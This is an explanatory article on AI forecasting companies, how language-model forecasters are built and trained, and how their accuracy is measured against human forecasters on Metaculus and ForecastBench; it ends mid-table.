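# AI Forecasting Startups and Language-Model Forecasters, 2024 to 2025

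## The companies, how their systems work, and tests on past questions

A language-model forecaster is a program that uses one or more large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to research a question about the future and produce a probability. No human edits the individual forecasts. Typical questions are whether a government will fall before the end of the year, whether one country will attack another, or what the value of an economic indicator will be next month. For decades, statisticians have forecast quantities with long records, such as electricity demand. Language-model forecasters, or bots, work on questions with too few past data for those methods, where a forecaster has to read the news, look for comparable cases and make a judgement.

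The human standard for forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on geopolitical questions, and Tetlock's team called the small group with the best record "superforecasters". Developers compare their bots with superforecasters and with "the crowd", the combined forecast of everyone who answers a question on a public forecasting site such as Metaculus. The crowd is hard to beat because its members' errors partly cancel, which makes the combined forecast more accurate than most members' own forecasts.

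The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², or (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster cannot gain by reporting anything other than an honest estimate. The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance. Easy questions therefore give everyone low scores, and a Brier score means little unless compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions.

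### The companies

Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips started FutureSearch in 2023. Both came from Metaculus. Schwarz had been its chief technology officer, according to FutureSearch's staff page, and Phillips had led its AI team, according to a FutureSearch press release. The company sells research and forecasts, with written reasons and sources, to anyone who opens an account. It has also published stock rankings, an early breakdown of OpenAI's revenue, and forecasts about AI itself. Schwarz said in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited 2026 interview, that the company was still trying out several lines of business after almost three years. In March 2024, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $606,600 grant to the company for a free public benchmark of how well language models forecast geopolitical events, according to the grant record, Good Ventures' *FutureSearch*.

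Mantic is a London company founded by Toby Shevlane, its chief executive and a former Google DeepMind researcher, and Ben Day, who has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported that Mantic raised $4 million in its first investment round. Before that, in September 2024, it received $610,000 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy. According to the grant record, Open Philanthropy's *Mantic*, the money was for making language models better forecasters and applying the technology to AI governance. Both companies thus had early money from a funder that cares about AI risk, well before it was clear that the product worked.

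Several smaller companies compete with them. Venia Veselovsky and Theo Summer run Preseen. Their investor Aditya Agarwal wrote in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (2026) that Preseen has pilot projects with large hedge funds. Cassi submits its system to the public leaderboard of ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares bots with superforecasters. Lightning Rod Labs trains small models to forecast by rewarding them for matching real outcomes.

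Some founders point to trading profits. At a prediction-market conference in 2026, one of them told the blogger Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believed both accounts and identified the companies as Preseen and FutureSearch in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Agarwal puts the Kalshi winnings at roughly $1.9 million and says they came before Preseen was a company.

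These are the founders' own accounts, and Schwarz gives reasons to discount such profits as evidence of forecasting skill. He told The Transcript Desk that most AI systems making money on the exchange Polymarket do so by quoting prices to other traders, exploiting price differences or reacting first to news. He said FutureSearch's own results on prediction markets fluctuate wildly because the sample is small. Founders whose bots lost money also have less reason to mention it at a conference. When Alexander asked the Kalshi trader whether he could repeat the feat, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money. A bot can make money on neglected, badly priced markets without being better than a good human at forecasting the questions that governments care about.

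### From a question to a probability

Most of these companies start with another laboratory's model and add a scaffold, which is code that directs the model's searches, prompts and repeated runs and combines the results. Mantic described its version in March 2026 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service for training models, and Mantic is a customer. One example question in the post is "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?"

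The scaffold first breaks the question into narrower ones that a search can answer, such as whether the United States has moved forces into the Caribbean, what President Trump has said, and how the Venezuelan economy is doing. Research agents, which are language models that can call a search tool and choose what to look up next, search for the answers. The scaffold then condenses their findings into a single prompt for the model that will make the prediction.

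Mantic asks that model for a set of scenarios rather than a single percentage. Each scenario has a weight and a probability curve for when the attack would come in that scenario. One scenario might be a naval build-up that leads to strikes within weeks, and another might be a long standoff. The scaffold adds up the weighted curves and calculates how much of the probability falls before the deadline.

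A language model gives somewhat different answers each time it runs on the same prompt, so a scaffold usually collects several forecasts. Five runs might give 20%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 45%, for an average of 30%. Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the average forecast never scores worse than the separate forecasts do on average. It scores better whenever they differ, and the improvement grows with the differences. Mantic's team found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Its best combination of five forecasts used two from a model Mantic had trained itself and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. According to Agarwal, Preseen seeks the same independence by sending separate agents to primary records and then reconciling their estimates.

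Some systems recalibrate their forecasts as a last step. If events that a bot puts at 80% happen 89% of the time, its forecasts are too close to 50%, and a developer can move them further away. The common method, Platt scaling, converts the probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies by a constant a, adds a constant b, and converts the result back to a probability. The developer chooses a and b to fit questions that have already resolved. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1), and the 30% for Venezuela becomes 22%. The constants can also fit peculiarities of one set of questions, so a score reported after the correction may overstate how well the system would do on new ones.

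Buyers get a forecast within minutes. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five, it returned 7%, with 212 sources and a list of reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would be likely to use a nasal spray against a mild illness. The forecast cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. The similar answers are some evidence of consistency, but nobody can score them before 2040.

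### Training on resolved questions

Until 2026, the most successful entrants in forecasting tournaments mostly used unmodified general-purpose models. In its March post, Mantic described replacing the prediction model with one trained for forecasting. The team trained gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download and modify, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" A language model had written the questions. They dated from August 2024 to December 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's original training data ended, so the team had answers that the model had not already been trained on.

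The team trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at a question, each with its own reasoning and probability, and each attempt earns a reward based on its Brier score. The algorithm then makes reasoning like that of the better-than-average attempts more likely. The team preferred the Brier score to the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome and can fall without limit after one confident mistake.

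Mantic's team tested the trained model on questions from a Metaculus bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. They used a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, about half the trained model's score, because most proposed events do not happen. Without Mantic's research and scenario tools, training added only 3 points.

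The training questions run through the months of the test and beyond, which is a weakness. The model never saw the test questions, but it may have learned facts about 2025 along with better judgement. In a 2024 discussion of a similar idea, FutureSearch staff warned that part of what a model learns from resolved questions is how the world turned out.

*Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), published by Thinking Machines Lab on 24 November, describes how Mantic went on to train a model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, to do the research as well as the prediction. The team first had to find enough questions. About 848,000 numerical questions had resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after the team removed duplicates, sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices, and trivia such as video views. So it had language models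 write 45,000 more from news reports. One asked how many vessels Japan's foreign ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by 30 June 2026.

The agent also needed search tools that return only information that was available on the question's date. Mantic built its own databases for this, including a copy of Wikipedia's complete revision history, which lets the agent search Wikipedia as it stood on any past day. The training run would have taken about nine years with outside services because of their usage limits.

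The last problem was that a model that learns from single outcomes can become overconfident because of luck. In a simulation of 250 outcomes, an overconfident forecast scored higher than a well-calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average because its bad results were much less severe. To correct for this, the team rewarded the agent partly for the actual outcome and partly for the score it could expect if a reference forecast were correct. The reference forecast came from an ensemble of leading models working on the same question.

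Mantic then compared the agent with other models on 200 numerical questions that it had kept out of training, all with forecast dates after 15 September 2026. The agent was about as accurate, by the logarithmic score, as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, at its medium setting, and each forecast cost a fifteenth as much. Mantic ran this test itself and published the results on the website of the company whose training service it used. They appeared on 24 November, so no question can have looked more than about ten weeks ahead. The reference forecasts also pulled the agent towards the leading models' forecasts, which makes its similar accuracy less surprising. The lower cost is the firmer finding, and it lets customers ask for many more forecasts. Mantic's team used the agent to make 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for the companies in the S&P 500 under 50 scenarios.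 These forecasts came in pairs, one assuming that the scenario happens and one assuming that it does not, so at most one of each pair can ever be checked against an outcome.

### Why tests on past questions mislead

Mantic's comparisons are backtests, in which the system forecasts questions whose answers already exist and the tester tries to keep those answers from it. Backtests give results quickly. Schwarz told The Transcript Desk that FutureSearch could rate a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, when a live tournament would have taken weeks or months. But backtests are vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the system through its training data or its searches.

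The best-known case is FiveThirtyNine, a bot released in September 2024 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the bot performed about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and argued that it was superhuman because such crowds mostly are. The system was simple. A prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was an AI "superhuman at forecasting". The model searched for news articles, summarised the facts, listed and weighed reasons on each side, corrected for the press's bias towards negative and sensational news, and checked its tentative probability before giving a final one.

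The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. Phan and colleagues took October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data and restricted its searches to articles from before a set date. The bot's forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 87.7% of the questions, and the crowd's for 87.0%. By this measure, a forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. The bot's Brier score was 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's 0.0952. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, reports that the bot scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling, which is worse than the crowd.

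Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on language-model forecasting, then ran the Center's code on 324 newer questions and posted the result informally on social media. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The newer questions were evidently harder, since the crowd did worse on them too, but the bot had gone from nearly tying the crowd to trailing it by 0.054. The result shows that the bot did not match the crowd's accuracy, as claimed, on the next set of questions anyone tried. It does not prove that leakage caused the original score, because the questions changed along with the opportunities for leakage.

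FutureSearch criticised FiveThirtyNine and three other 2024 papers in a post on the forum LessWrong that month. The company first disclosed its interest in the question, since much of its own work would be obsolete if thin wrappers around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. It cited Halawi's result and data contamination against FiveThirtyNine, and asked whether the bot would still have beaten the crowd if the crowd's forecasts had been recalibrated in the same way.

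FutureSearch argued that Schoenegger and colleagues used too loose a test when they reported that the median of 12 language models rivalled a human crowd. They tested 31 questions and treated two groups as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by that rule it was also equivalent to anyone scoring up to 0.271, including a person who answers 50% every time. In the paper by Hsieh and colleagues, FutureSearch found a sample forecast based on invented base rates and a reliance on Google's date filter, which is known to let later pages through. It thought much better of Halawi's own paper and objected mainly to the title, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, because the system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149 and the paper elsewhere treats a difference of 0.02 as large.

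After readers objected, FutureSearch withdrew its critique's claim about how the Center had built its human baseline and corrected its description of the 12 models, three of which did have internet access. One reader also argued that matching the crowd is too high a bar for "human-level", and the company replied that the bar came from the papers themselves. On the Center's launch page, Phan and colleagues defend "superhuman" in a limited sense, meaning accuracy around the level of the crowd, much as researchers call an image classifier superhuman on one dataset although doctored pictures can fool it. They concede that the bot does poorly on very recent events. Halawi's test, however, put the crowd-level accuracy itself in doubt.

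*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) describes how answers can leak into tests on past questions. The choice of questions can give answers away. If a tester in 2025 collects only questions that have already resolved, any that ask whether something will happen before 2030 must have the answer "yes", because they could not have resolved to "no" yet. Search can also leak answers, because websites revise articles without changing the date, and a search engine that has learned from later events may rank pages highly that mattered only in hindsight. Finally, the model's official cutoff date can be wrong, or later rounds of training can add newer facts.

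Mantic and FutureSearch now use a frozen copy of the internet, which deals with the leaks through search but not the other two. In 2024, FutureSearch listed retrospective testing among its red flags. By 2026, Schwarz was telling The Transcript Desk that the company relied mostly on such tests, using a stored snapshot of the web and models whose training ended before the events. Outsiders have to take the company's word that these precautions are sufficient.

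A research group at the hedge fund Bridgewater made a more careful case for its system, the AIA Forecaster. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents search the news and forecast separately, a supervising agent reconciles their disagreements, and a statistical correction is then applied. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, a difference too small for the test to distinguish them. The team also tried the system on questions from heavily traded prediction markets, where it did worse than the market price, although a blend of the two beat the price alone. Finally, the team ran a live test on 64 markets that were still open, so no answers could leak. Sixty-four questions are far too few to detect a difference of 0.003, but they can expose a system whose accuracy came from seeing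 the answers.

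## Live tournaments against professional forecasters on Metaculus

Live tournaments prevent leakage because bots submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus has run such tournaments since July 2024, first as AI Benchmarking and now as FutureEval. In most of them, it has also asked ten paid Pro Forecasters, or Pros, some of the bots' questions. It chose the Pros for their accuracy on the site and their clear written reasoning.

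### How Metaculus compares bots with Pros

The design has changed little since 2024. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. A question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Metaculus picked about a third of the questions at random for the Pros, who had three days to answer each one and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

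Metaculus then combines the best bots into a team. It ranks all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and takes the top ten, because choosing the team on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on them. On yes-or-no questions, it uses the median of the team's forecasts, and it combines the Pros' forecasts in the same way.

The comparison uses the logarithmic score, or log score, which underlies all of the site's scores, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. The head-to-head score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100:

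head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome ÷ Pros' probability of it)

Suppose the Pros give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −13. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about +41. If the true chance was 80%, the bots lose 2.6 points on average, which is small compared with the swings on single questions.

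A forecaster can also gain points from a forecast based on a factual error. In late 2024, the leading bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company, apparently because it put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion instead of the actual $3.6 trillion. The Pros, who had the correct value, gave Nvidia a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points.

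### The results

A score below zero in the table means the bots did worse than the Pros. The 95% interval is the range of average scores that fit the data reasonably well. Q3 2024 means the third quarter of 2024.

| Tournament | Shared questions | Bots in the team | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 113 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 96 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
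| Q1 2025 | 96 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | about 100 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The 2024 counts give less weight to related questions. For summer 2026, the table gives the usual number of Pro questions and an interval calculated from the p-value. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so two equally accurate teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time.

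For a sense of scale, suppose every event is a coin toss and the Pros always forecast 50%. Bots that randomly forecast 21% or 79% would score about −20, while those that randomly forecast 42% or 58% would score about −1.3.

Metaculus also held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but its later reports list no comparison with Pros for that season. The gap shrank from 20 points to about 1 between two measurements roughly half a year apart, and the tournament results cannot show when in that time the bots caught up.

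#### Why the early claim of progress was premature

Metaculus published the Q4 2024 result in early 2025 with the headline finding that bots were closing the gap. The bots' score against the Pros had risen by 2.4 points, but the old and new scores were each uncertain by about 10 points either way. The bot team had also shrunk from nine bots to one, because the selection method then allowed any team size up to ten and a bot called pgodzinai had done best on its own. The Pros' lead in Q4 was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the bots were nearly equal, since the interval of −18.8 to 1 is also consistent with a very large lead. The next two scores were −17.7 and −20.03.

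The bots of 2024 overestimated how likely events were. In Q3, Metaculus found that events to which the bot team gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. The bots' forecasts were also inconsistent across related questions. For example, the probability that all cryptocurrencies together are worth more than $1.5 trillion must equal the probability that they are worth more than $2 trillion plus the probability that they are worth something in between. On sets of questions like this, the bot team's probabilities for the two parts added up to 1.24 times its probability for the whole on average, compared with 1.02 times for the Pros.

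New question types explain some of the drop in 2025. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025. In their Metaculus report on that tournament, Wilson and Bash say the bots scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions and −9.8 on yes-or-no questions. In Q2 the yes-or-no score was −14.8. Over the year, the bots did not gain on the Pros on yes-or-no questions, the only type used in all four tournaments.

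The bots had probably improved all the same. Metaculus kept entering a simple bot that ran on GPT-4o, and its rank fell from 4th of 55 in Q3 2024 to 82nd of 96 in Q2 2025 as stronger bots overtook it. The comparison is rough because the bot's news source and instructions changed slightly. The Pros may have improved too. Those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had.

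#### Why the 2026 results do not prove equality

The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to attribute to luck. The two intervals are far apart, and the score on yes-or-no questions rose from −14.8 to −2.51. The improvement also fits the results of a different test, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

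The spring result doesn't settle whether the bots are now as accurate as the Pros, because its interval allows for a Pro lead of nearly 5 points or a bot lead of more than 2. An interval narrows only with the square root of the number of questions, so Metaculus would need about 13 times as many shared questions, or roughly 1,300, to narrow this one from 3.6 points either way to 1. Collecting them would take more than four years at 100 per tournament and three tournaments a year, and the bots would have changed long before then.

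The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Forecasts varied more from question to question, and reaching the same precision would take nearly 4,000 questions. Wilson also found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784), so the move from −1.25 to −0.26 is not evidence that the bots are still gaining.

In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they did better, which brought their average score close to the Pros'. A slightly less confident team would produce this pattern. Like the bots that said 70% when the Pros said 80%, it would score a little worse than the Pros when the expected outcome happened and much better when it didn't.

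Bots may have an advantage in how they enter numerical forecasts, the one question type on which they beat the Pros in spring (+3.47). A bot submits its whole probability curve through software and can put all the weight on whole numbers when a question asks for, say, a count of aircraft, whereas a person has to draw the curve on a screen. Metaculus converts such questions to a fairer format when it notices the problem. It also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range. This protects bots from their worst mistakes, but the website also prevents people from making forecasts that bad.

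The team that nearly tied the Pros was made up of bots from several makers, and no company sells it. In spring, the top-ranked bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots lowered the score, and in summer the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Individual bots have nonetheless moved up the rankings. All ten Pros outscored every bot in both 2025 tournaments, but nine did in spring 2026 and only four did that summer. These counts are weaker evidence than the team scores because, with dozens of bots in the ranking, one or two will place high by luck.

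### Companies against hobbyists

Metaculus ranks the bots by Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. It adds up each bot's Peer scores over the tournament, and a bot scores zero on any question it skips.

In these tournaments, companies have no clear lead over people who build bots in their spare time. One of Metaculus's own simple bots, running on OpenAI's o1, won in Q1 2025, and Mantic was the best outside entrant. In Q2, the three best outside bot-makers were all hobbyists or students, including the winner, Panshul42. By their own estimates, none of the three had spent more than 80 hours on their bot. The companies Goodheart Labs, Mantic and Lightning Rod Labs came next.

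In spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, another hobbyist's bot, finished first. Preseen's two entries came 2nd and 5th, Mantic's came 4th and Cassi's came 6th. Seven of the top ten bot-makers were hobbyists. Average scores in the top ten ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 per question, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so the order within the top ten means little, and Mantic cannot be distinguished from the winner or the tenth-place bot. On the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, Mantic came 19th in a joint ranking of people and bots.

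FutureSearch finished 41st, mostly because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Its average score would have put it in the top five, but 51 questions are too few to tell whether that was due to skill.

Anyone can rent the same leading models that the companies use, and a few weeks of evening work on top of them has been enough to match the companies on tournament questions. The companies' work may still have value, since customers may also pay for speed, explanations or thousands of forecasts at once.

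### What makes a bot better

In the first year, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus's own bots are deliberately simple. Each one searches the news, then follows a prompt of about 30 lines that asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one way the answer could turn out "no" and one way "yes". The bot does this five times and combines the answers. Bots of this kind came 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four tournaments, ahead of many with elaborate scaffolds.

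The plain bots succeeded partly because they often ran on a better model than their rivals, as most outside entrants avoided o1 and its successor o3 because of the cost. Comparing bots on the same model is a fairer way to judge what a scaffold adds. Wilson and Bash found that in Q1 2025 a GPT-4o bot called twsummerbot, which chose its own searches, came 8th, while Metaculus's plain GPT-4o bot came 44th of 45. Most other prize winners had only a small edge over the plain bot on their model, or used a mixture of models that ruled out a direct comparison.

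In autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot-makers who answered a survey were using a leading model, and Metaculus concluded that differences in scaffolding now mattered much more. The best plain bot came 14th of 134 that season and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

Metaculus estimated that the top five scaffolded bots in autumn 2025 beat the plain version by 5 to 11 Peer points per question, while leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the scaffolded bots' advantage equals roughly six months to a year of model progress, with a midpoint of about nine months. The estimate describes the best five of 134 entries, some of which will have been lucky, so a typical scaffold helps less. However, the estimate may be out of date. Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that it was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it was too low.

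It is less clear which parts of a scaffold improve a bot's score. Prize winners in the autumn survey averaged about 28 language-model calls per question, and the rest averaged about 7. According to Metaculus, bots that used more research sources also tended to score higher, while the hours people spent on their bots were almost unrelated to score. These are correlations among a few dozen volunteers, and a careful developer may do many things well at once, so the extra calls and sources may not explain the higher scores.

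The spring 2026 survey in Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers 48 tournament bots and shows that such findings are fragile. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots. Four passed the usual threshold for significance, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Metaculus can learn more from its own bots because it can change one thing at a time. In spring 2026 it ran eight models in a standard version and a version that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher for all eight. If the extra reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 250 tries. The comparisons were not fully independent, because they all used the same questions. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32 with longer reasoning.

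Metaculus ran eleven bots on the model DeepSeek-R1 with different research set-ups, and no search service was clearly best. The bot that used AskNews, Metaculus's usual news service, scored higher than one that did no research, but their uncertainty intervals overlapped.

### The Metaculus Cup

Most of the companies' best-known results come from a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, human or bot, and has about 50 to 60 questions a season. Mantic came 8th of about 550 entrants in summer 2025 and 4th of 539 that autumn. Preseen came 3rd of more than 1,100 in spring 2026.

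Bots did even better in the summer 2026 Cup. On 20 August, before it ended, they held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes was 1st, two people were 2nd and 3rd, and Cassi's and Mantic's bots were 4th and 5th. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete with the best people. He works with Preseen, and describes how its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. But he calls the Cup placings "exhibition results" and does not treat them as proof that bots are equal to human forecasters.

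A bot's overall rank in the Cup can overstate its skill because most entrants barely take part. The Cup adds up Peer scores, averages each one over the time a question is open, and gives zero for any question an entrant skips. An above-average forecaster who answers every question early will therefore outrank many equally good forecasters who answer fewer questions or answer later. This helps bots, which answer automatically. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's plain bots came 37th of 551 entrants, in the top 7%. It was also 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it well into the bottom half. In spring 2026, another plain bot came 33rd of 1,130 overall and 33rd of the 54 most active entrants.

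Bots in the Cup can also learn from their human competitors. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast when a question opens but reveals it later, and entrants can then revise their own. Mantic told Metaculus in early 2025 that its system used outside forecasts as well as news and economic data. Bots in the Pro tournaments have no crowd forecast to draw on.

Luck also plays a large part when a tournament has so few questions. The Cup of early 2025 had 42, and Metaculus's o1 bot came 25th of 617. Wilson and Bash warned against treating the bot as equal to a human in the top 5% on any given question. One question asked where the better of two Metaculus bots would finish. The o1 bot, then in 34th place, predicted its own rank much better than the crowd did and rose nine places when Metaculus scored the question.

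## Comparison with superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Philip Tetlock, launched it in 2024 with a grant from Open Philanthropy. AI systems can enter every two weeks, but the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. The institute therefore has to compare forecasts made on different questions, as much as two years apart, whereas Metaculus compares bots with its own Pros on the same questions. Much of the dispute over ForecastBench's results is about how well forecasts on different questions can be compared.

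### How the benchmark works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's design. As in Metaculus's tournaments, forecasts are due before anyone knows the outcomes. A program generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, from templates and public data series. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its 30-day average over the previous year. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

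The other half, the market questions, come from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Most concern single events, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. A round now has 250 questions of each type. The institute scores the two types separately and averages the results. AI teams get 24 hours to answer, which is too little time for people to answer the questions by hand.

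The institute chose 200 questions from the July 2024 round for human forecasters to answer. It recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook and the survey site Prolific, and each answered 20 questions in an hour. It also paid 39 superforecasters at least $1,000 each to take part for nine days. Each superforecaster first answered 20 questions alone. About halfway through, the institute let them see and discuss one another's forecasts and answer more questions. Each question received an average of about 49 forecasts from the public and eight from superforecasters, and the institute used each group's median forecast.

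The superforecasters were clearly the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. For each market question, the model's prompt included the probability then showing on the site the question came from. The best model without these probabilities scored 0.136.

Models did worst on questions about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen or only one. GPT-4o, the best model on a set that included such pairs, scored 0.130. The superforecasters had not answered the paired questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their forecasts for the separate events as if the events were unrelated. This crude method still gave the superforecasters a better score, 0.076.

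### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The institute estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. It cannot test a 2026 model on the 2024 questions because the model's training data may include the outcomes.

For dataset questions, the estimate relies on models that took part in several rounds. The institute treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. Suppose the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and model B beats model A by 0.02 on the 2025 questions. The method then puts the superforecasters 0.01 ahead of model B, even though the two never answered the same question.

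This works only if model A forecasts equally well in both years. If model A's knowledge is out of date by 2025, model B will look better than it is. To limit this error, the institute stops using a model in these estimates a year after its training data ends, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that reconstructs the scoring from the benchmark's public code.

A market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Subtracting the market's score on these, 0.1003, from the superforecasters' 0.0830 gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. The leaderboard then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 at the time, to return the score to the usual scale, giving 0.0596.

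Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown this number as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.0596 converts to an index of 75.6. A forecaster would get the same index by giving a 75.6% chance to every event that happened and a 24.4% chance to every event that did not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

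Unlike the Brier score, the index can reward dishonest forecasts. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a higher index by answering 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index rewards honest forecasts too, then withdrew the claim. The flaw does not change the rankings, because converting a given set of Brier scores to the index keeps them in the same order.

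The index can also mislead when compared across dates. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old. The market had done worse on the newly resolved questions, which raised the average difficulty and lowered everyone's index. Comparisons on the same day avoid this problem because every entry gets the same adjustment.

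The institute tested its adjustment in simulations where it knew the forecasters' true ranking. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. The adjustment helps a lot, but errors that barely affect a ranking of hundreds of entries can still matter when comparing two that are nearly tied.

### From a human lead to a near tie

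In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). On the Brier Index, where higher is better, these scores are 71.5 and 68.2, roughly what forecasters would get by always giving 72% or 68% probability to the outcome that occurred. The median public forecast had fallen from 2nd place to 22nd in a year, but it was easier to beat than the superforecasters because members of the public had spent about three minutes on each question.

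Bastani and colleagues also drew a straight line through the scores of successive leading models to project when the best AI would match the superforecasters. The institute repeated the projection twice in the following months.

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
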